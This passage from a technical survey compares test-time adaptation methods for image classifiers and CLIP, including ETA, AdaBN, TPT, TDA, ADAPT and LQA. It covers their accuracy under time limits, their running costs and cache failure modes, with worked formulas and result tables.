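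ETA does better when batches arrive more slowly. It reaches 48.4% without a time limit, so it should overtake AdaBN on average once it can serve about two-thirds of the batches. This requires an interval of roughly 65 milliseconds between batches.

Continuous utility applies to a user who submits each batch as soon as the previous predictions appear. Every prediction counts, but late ones count for less. Tempora multiplies accuracy by

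κ = 1 / (1 + d/(T − λ))

where d is the delay beyond the normal inference time λ, and T is the response time at which a prediction loses half its value. For ETA, d is about 58 milliseconds. With T = 50 and λ = 39.9, κ is about 0.15, so an accuracy of 48.4% is worth only 7.2%. With T = 1,000, κ is 0.94 and the delay hardly matters. A user who paused for 60 milliseconds between batches would not notice the delay at all, because ETA would finish its update during the pause.

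Amortised utility is a model's average accuracy when the total extra time for adaptation is limited, as on a drone with a fixed battery. The model adapts until it has used up this time and then runs frozen, and the average covers both phases.

The strictest version of each test gave these utilities:

| ResNet-50 | Full load | T = 50 ms | 1-second budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
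| NEO | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% |
| AdaBN | 30.8% | 28.4% | 31.7% |
| Tent | 16.6% | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| ETA | 18.7% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| SHOT-IM | 13.5% | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| CMF | 11.5% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| SAR | 7.8% | 2.7% | 0.4% |

### Why freezing early destroyed most models

With a budget of one second, ETA adapts on about 18 of the 781 batches and then freezes. Its accuracy is 33.4% before freezing and 0.1% afterwards, which is chance level. All other gradient-based methods except SHOT-IM also fall to 0.1%.

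Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to immature running statistics. While these methods adapt, they normalise each batch with its own mean and standard deviation. Once frozen, the model relies on new running averages, which have had only a few batches to form. SHOT-IM keeps the source model's running statistics, so it has usable values whenever adaptation stops.

For example, suppose a running average of the variance starts at a default of 1 and gives each new batch a weight of 0.1. After 18 batches, the default still makes up 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%, of the average. If a channel's true variance is 0.01, the stored variance is 0.85 × 0.01 + 0.15 × 1 ≈ 0.16. The layer then divides by 0.4 instead of 0.1, so the channel's normalised outputs are a quarter of the correct size. A ResNet-50 has 53 normalisation layers, and these errors can build up across them.

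Immature statistics may not explain every case. DeYO's accuracy was 8.7% while it was still adapting, compared with 31.7% for AdaBN, which uses batch statistics alone.

If running statistics are the cause, the failure comes from how the model stops adapting, and the few gradient steps may be harmless. A system could stop the gradient steps but keep recomputing the batch statistics, which takes about 1.2 milliseconds per batch. Over 781 batches, this would take 0.94 seconds, almost all of a one-second budget. A two-second budget would leave time for about 18 gradient steps. Models with layer normalisation should not fail in this way, since they have no running statistics.

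### Which methods win under time pressure

Sreeram and colleagues tested the methods on the ResNet-50 under 16 time limits for each of the 15 corruptions, for a total of 240 tests. ETA was the most accurate method in 103 tests, more than any other method, and most of these were under moderate limits. Without a time limit, it was not the most accurate on any corruption. CMF was the most accurate on 10 of the 15 corruptions without a time limit, but in only 29 of the timed tests, and it did worse than the unadapted model in 79.

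The number of wins depends on how many strict and relaxed limits the benchmark includes, but the change in ranking does not. At full load, the timed ranking has almost no relation to the untimed one (average rank correlation of −0.19), while at a quarter of full load the two nearly agree (0.97).

The results also depend on the model and the hardware. On a ViT-Base, where recomputing batch statistics is impossible, NEO won 81 of 225 timed tests but no untimed ones. The winners changed again on a Raspberry Pi, which has no powerful graphics card, because gradient-based methods are less well optimised for ordinary processors.

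Tempora's tests run each method's normal procedure on every batch, regardless of the load. Sreeram and colleagues call for methods that adjust their work to the time available. One simple way is to update less often. At 70% load, a batch arrives every 56.4 milliseconds, and ETA needs 41 milliseconds to predict and 57 to update. If it updated only on every fourth batch, it could catch up on the other three and no longer lose batches, though it would learn more slowly.

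Tempora does not test forward-only optimisation, but the run times above indicate how these methods would perform. FOA with 28 candidates takes about 28 times as long as inference, so at full load it could serve about one batch in 28. Even with perfect accuracy, its utility would be below 4%. PACE would have the same problem whenever it was searching, but could keep up once it stopped.

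## Image-text models: prompt tuning and training-free adaptation

The classifiers discussed so far have a final layer trained on a fixed list of classes. Image-text models instead compute this layer from the class names, so a method can adapt the classifier through the text without changing the image network.

### How CLIP classifies

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them together on pairs of images and texts from the web, so that an image and a matching text produce similar vectors. To classify an image, CLIP needs a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns the text for class k into a vector tₖ, the image encoder turns the image into a vector x, and the probability of class k is

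pₖ = exp(tₖ·x / τ) / Σⱼ exp(tⱼ·x / τ)

All vectors have length 1, so tₖ·x is the cosine similarity between tₖ and x. The small temperature τ magnifies differences between similarities. With τ = 0.01, similarities of 0.25 for "dog" and 0.24 for "wolf" give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27.

An ordinary final layer does the same calculation with trained weights in place of the text vectors. Changing the text vectors therefore moves the boundaries between classes. Like NEO and activation shifting, it cannot separate two images that the image encoder has mapped to the same vector.

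### TPT: a new prompt for every image

Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), from *Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (2022), adjusts the words around the class name. It treats them as vectors of numbers, which an optimiser can change gradually. For each image, TPT does the following:

1. It makes 63 altered copies with AugMix and one lightly altered copy.
2. CLIP predicts a class for each copy, and TPT keeps the copies with the lowest prediction entropy.
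3. TPT averages the predictions for these copies and computes the entropy of the average.
4. A backward pass carries the gradient through the text encoder to the prompt, and the optimiser takes one step.
5. CLIP classifies the lightly altered copy with the new prompt, and TPT restores the original prompt before the next image.

TPT uses the same loss as MEMO, but MEMO uses every copy and updates the whole network. TPT's filter drops some copies, such as those in which the alteration has made the object hard to recognise.

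TPT is slow because the prompt it tunes applies to every class. Unadapted CLIP computes its text vectors once and reuses them, but each time TPT changes the prompt, the text encoder has to process all 1,000 ImageNet class names again. The backward pass has to go through all of them too.

*LQA* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly lists TPT among the backpropagation-free methods. The TPT paper names the backward pass as a limitation. The mistake may arise because TPT leaves CLIP's weights frozen.

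Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, adapt the prompt once to the list of class names, which avoids the extra computation for each image. However, their method first needs training on source data.

### TDA: a cache of confident features

Karmanov, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, propose TDA, which works without a backward pass or minimising a loss. It stores the vectors of earlier test images and compares each new image with them. T3A used a similar idea earlier, but it averages its stored vectors into prototypes, while TDA keeps them separate.

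TDA's positive cache holds up to three image vectors per class, each labelled with the class that CLIP predicted. When a class is full, a new image replaces the entry with the highest entropy, provided its own entropy is lower. A negative cache holds up to two vectors per class from images with moderate entropy, and flags every class to which CLIP gave a probability above 0.03. The score of class k is

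sₖ = tₖ·x + Σ A(x·q) − Σ A(x·r), where A(z) = α·exp(−β(1 − z))

The first sum runs over the positive entries q labelled k, and the second over the negative entries r that flag k. The function A gives most weight to close neighbours. (The TDA paper has a minus sign both in the negative labels and in front of the negative term, so they would cancel. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the formula with a single minus, which fits the purpose of the negative cache.)

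Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.26 with the text for "wolf" and 0.25 with the text for "dog". The positive cache holds one dog, with a similarity of 0.9 to the new image, and one wolf, with a similarity of 0.6. With α = 0.05 and β = 5, the scores are

dog: 0.25 + 0.05·exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.280

wolf: 0.26 + 0.05·exp(−2) ≈ 0.267

The prediction changes from wolf to dog. If the negative cache also held an image flagged for "wolf" and "fox" with a similarity of 0.8, both classes would lose another 0.05·exp(−1) ≈ 0.018.

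On ordinary ImageNet photographs, CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder scored 59.8%. Using either of TDA's caches alone raised accuracy to 60.8%, and using both raised it to 61.4%. Karmanov and colleagues chose TDA's settings on the ImageNet validation set, so the results on other datasets are a fairer test.

### ADAPT: one Gaussian per class

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment*, also store confident image vectors, up to 16 per class, but use them to estimate how each class is distributed. Their method, ADAPT, assumes that the vectors of class k follow a Gaussian with mean μₖ and a covariance matrix C that all classes share. Apart from a constant, the log of the density is

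−½ (x − μₖ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μₖ)

Multiplying this out gives one term that contains only x. It is the same for every class, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves a linear score:

gₖ = (C⁻¹μₖ)·x − ½ μₖᵀC⁻¹μₖ

Suppose two classes have means (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the variance within each class is 1 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second. An image at (0.9, 0.6) is closer to the first mean, but the second class scores higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.4. Vectors of the same class vary little in the second coordinate, so a value of 0.6 there is strong evidence against the first class.

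The mean μₖ is 90% the average of the stored vectors and 10% the text vector tₖ. Sharing C matters because 16 vectors are far too few to estimate a separate covariance matrix for each class in hundreds of dimensions. The final probability combines the Gaussian score with CLIP's original probability pₖ and a cache term:

zₖ ∝ pₖ · exp(gₖ + Σⱼ wⱼ pⱼₖ)

Here j runs over the images stored for class k, wⱼ is the similarity between image j and the new image (with negative values set to zero), and pⱼₖ is CLIP's probability of class k for image j. This resembles LAME's update, but uses stored images instead of the other images in the batch.

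The parts of ADAPT depend on each other. On ImageNet-C, CLIP's accuracy was 25.5% without adaptation. With stored images, updating only the means raised it to 25.7%, updating only the covariance lowered it to 19.5%, and updating both raised it to 28.6%. Without stored images, updating the covariance lowered it to 9.6%.

### Accuracy and run time

Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on ImageNet-C, using CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder:

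| Method | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 13.6% | 21.8% | 39.3% | 24.3% | 25.5% |
| TPT | 11.2% | 24.0% | 42.7% | 27.8% | 27.4% |
| TDA | 16.0% | 24.4% | 42.6% | 27.3% | 28.3% |
| ADAPT | 16.2% | 24.3% | 43.0% | 27.7% | 28.6% |

The three methods perform almost equally on corruptions other than noise. TDA's whole lead over TPT comes from the three noise corruptions, on which TPT does worse than unadapted CLIP. TPT also lowers accuracy slightly on frosted glass and low contrast. CLIP's accuracy is below 20% on six of the fifteen corruptions. TPT lowers accuracy on five of those six and raises it on the other nine. When most predictions are wrong, the confident predictions for copies of an image probably often agree on a wrong class, and TPT then raises the probability of that class.

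None of the methods gains much more than 3 points, whereas methods that update the normalisation layers gained up to 16 points on the ViT-Base trained on ImageNet labels. That model differs from CLIP in other ways, but one would expect a small gain from methods that leave the image encoder unchanged. TPT also leaves it unchanged, although it uses backpropagation.

The differences are larger on natural shifts. The table also includes TPS, a gradient-based method that minimises the same loss as TPT but adds a learned shift directly to the text vectors, so its gradient doesn't have to pass through the text encoder. The times are for the 50,000 ordinary ImageNet validation images:

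| Method | ImageNet-A | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | 47.8% | 60.9% | 74.0% | 46.1% | 8 min | 0.79 GB |
| TPT | 54.8% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 48.0% | 9 h 45 min | 4.29 GB |
| TPS | 59.2% | 63.8% | 77.5% | 49.6% | 1 h 19 min | 1.71 GB |
| TDA | 60.1% | 64.7% | 80.2% | 50.5% | 50 min | 0.84 GB |
| ADAPT | 63.3% | 64.6% | 80.7% | 53.1% | 1 h 11 min | 0.93 GB |

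TPS avoids TPT's repeated passes through the text encoder and takes only slightly longer than ADAPT, which avoids backpropagation altogether. Those passes therefore account for most of TPT's running time.

Part of ADAPT's lead comes from using GPT-written class descriptions in its main results. With CLIP's plain template instead, ADAPT scored 27.5% on ImageNet-C, about the same as TPT and below TDA's 28.3%.

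### The same prompt for every method

*The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) criticises papers that copy baseline results from other papers that used different prompts. The TDA paper, for example, averages 80 prompts for its CLIP baseline but takes its TPT figures from the TPT paper. With a ResNet-50, it reports an average of 49.6% for TDA and 47.3% for TPT over ImageNet and the four shifted datasets above.

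When Sheng and colleagues reran 15 methods with the single template "a photo of a [CLASS]", the order reversed. The table shows some of their results with CLIP's ResNet-50. The fine-grained datasets cover subjects such as pets, cars, textures and satellite images.

| Method | Backward pass? | Many copies per image? | ImageNet and four shifts | Ten fine-grained datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | no | no | 44.2% | 55.8% |
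| TPT | yes | yes | 47.2% | 57.8% |
| MTA | no | yes | 47.2% | 56.8% |
| ZERO | no | yes | 47.5% | 55.8% |
| TDA | no | no | 45.8% | 58.1% |
| BoostAdapter | no | yes | 48.1% | 58.6% |

On ImageNet and its shifted versions, using many augmented copies of each image matters more than backpropagation. ZERO makes the same kind of copies as TPT but takes a vote among the confident ones instead of a gradient step, and scores slightly higher than TPT. BoostAdapter adds such copies to a cache and scores highest. DMN, another cache method, scored 47.7% with many copies and 44.6% with one.

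MTA finds the point where the copies' vectors cluster most densely. *On the test-time zero-shot generalization of vision-language models* (2024), which introduced MTA, reports that it is more accurate and much faster than prompt tuning. Sheng and colleagues confirm that it is much faster, but in their tests it only equals TPT's accuracy on the ImageNet datasets and is a point behind on the fine-grained ones. TPT also beats ZERO by 2 points on the fine-grained datasets, so the gradient step seems to help there. TDA does better still, perhaps because these datasets have fewer classes and similar images recur more often.

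The benchmark does not include ImageNet-C, so it leaves open whether TDA's advantage on noise would survive with equal prompts.

The two papers also disagree with Zhang and colleagues about speed. TPT takes 48 times as long as TDA in the TDA paper, 12 times in the ADAPT paper and 6 times in the benchmark. Sheng and colleagues measured 70 milliseconds per image for unadapted CLIP, while the ADAPT paper's 8 minutes is about 10 milliseconds per image on the same type of card. Loading and preparing the images probably takes most of the time in the benchmark, which makes the methods look closer in speed.

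Every method that Sheng and colleagues tested for calibration on the ImageNet datasets made calibration worse. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.1% for unadapted CLIP, 11.5% for TDA and 16.4% for TPT. *Doubly Debiased Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2025) warns that tuning a prompt only on unlabelled images can produce confident mistakes. But the highest ECE, 53.0%, came from ECALP, which spreads labels between similar images without backpropagation.

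### Errors that stay in the cache

In the example above, the cached "dog" turned a prediction of "wolf" into "dog". If that cached image really showed a wolf, the same calculation would have turned a correct answer into a wrong one. TDA replaces an entry only when an image with lower entropy arrives, so more confident mistakes stay in the cache longer. An entry can also become outdated, as in T3A.

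The order of the images therefore affects accuracy. Zhang and colleagues ran ADAPT on ImageNet-C with the images in three different orders. Accuracy was 29.1% when the images CLIP was most confident about came first, 28.6% in random order and 27.3% when the least confident came first. The gain over unadapted CLIP was twice as large with the best order as with the worst.

Manipulated images in the stream can also make cache methods less accurate on unmanipulated ones. When Sheng and colleagues mixed some in, TDA's average accuracy on the unmanipulated images of the fine-grained datasets fell from 58.1% to 56.5%. Most of the drop came from satellite images, where accuracy fell from 33.3% to 23.1%, the level of unadapted CLIP. On the same dataset, the accuracy of DMN with one copy per image fell from 35.8% to 14.8%. Sheng and colleagues suspect that these methods store the manipulated images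 and use them in later predictions.

TPT avoids all three problems because, like MEMO, it resets after each image. The reset also means that earlier images can't improve its predictions on later ones. It doesn't protect TPT when the current image has been manipulated. On images manipulated to fool CLIP's ViT-B/16, TPT was right only 1.9% of the time, compared with 37.7% for ZERO's vote.

Newer methods try to make the memory less dependent on a few images. *ETTA* (2025) updates its stored vectors with every test image instead of only the most confident ones. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cache with one running average per class, weighted by CLIP's confidence. This also avoids searching a cache that grows with the number of classes. In their tests, TDA's cache search halved CLIP's speed. The average dilutes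 a single mistake, but repeated mistakes still shift it.

### LQA: a cache on a quantised model

LQA, by Wang and colleagues, combines a TDA-style cache with a quantised CLIP. They tested an 8-bit version and a 4-bit version, LQA-Lite, on single images and compared them with full-precision methods. Their published averages for LQA include clean images, while those for TDA and SAR do not. Averaging only the fifteen corruptions for every method gives these results:

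| Method | Backward pass? | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted CLIP | no | 60.2% | 32.0% |
| Tent | yes | 62.3% | 34.8% |
| EATA | yes | 65.1% | 40.6% |
| SAR | yes | 66.9% | 38.4% |
| TDA | no | 65.3% | 38.5% |
| LQA, 8-bit | no | 65.3% | 38.5% |
| LQA-Lite, 4-bit | no | 63.3% | 36.5% |

The cache works as well at 8 bits as at full precision, but accuracy drops by about 2 points at 4 bits. Wang and colleagues report that LQA improves accuracy over unadapted CLIP by 4.5 points across seven datasets. Its reported lead over TDA is 0.6 points, and nearly all of that disappears when the clean images are left out.

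A gradient-based method has the highest average accuracy on each of the two corruption benchmarks, but taking gradient steps on single images can also reduce accuracy sharply. On CIFAR-10-C, Tent raised accuracy on pixelated images from 48.5% to 67.5%, compared with 54.8% for TDA. Under Gaussian noise, Tent lowered accuracy from 37.7% to 16.4%, while TDA reached 44.0%.

LQA's clearest advantage is its low memory use. EATA needs more than 2,700 MB, full-precision TDA 356 MB, LQA 197 MB and LQA-Lite 140 MB. Wang and colleagues report a reduction of up to 19.9 times, comparing EATA with the 4-bit model. Replacing EATA with TDA already reduces memory almost eightfold, and quantisation reduces it by a further factor of about 2.5. The speed figures are harder to use because the paper gives both 26.0 and 11.4 milliseconds per image for the 8-bit version.
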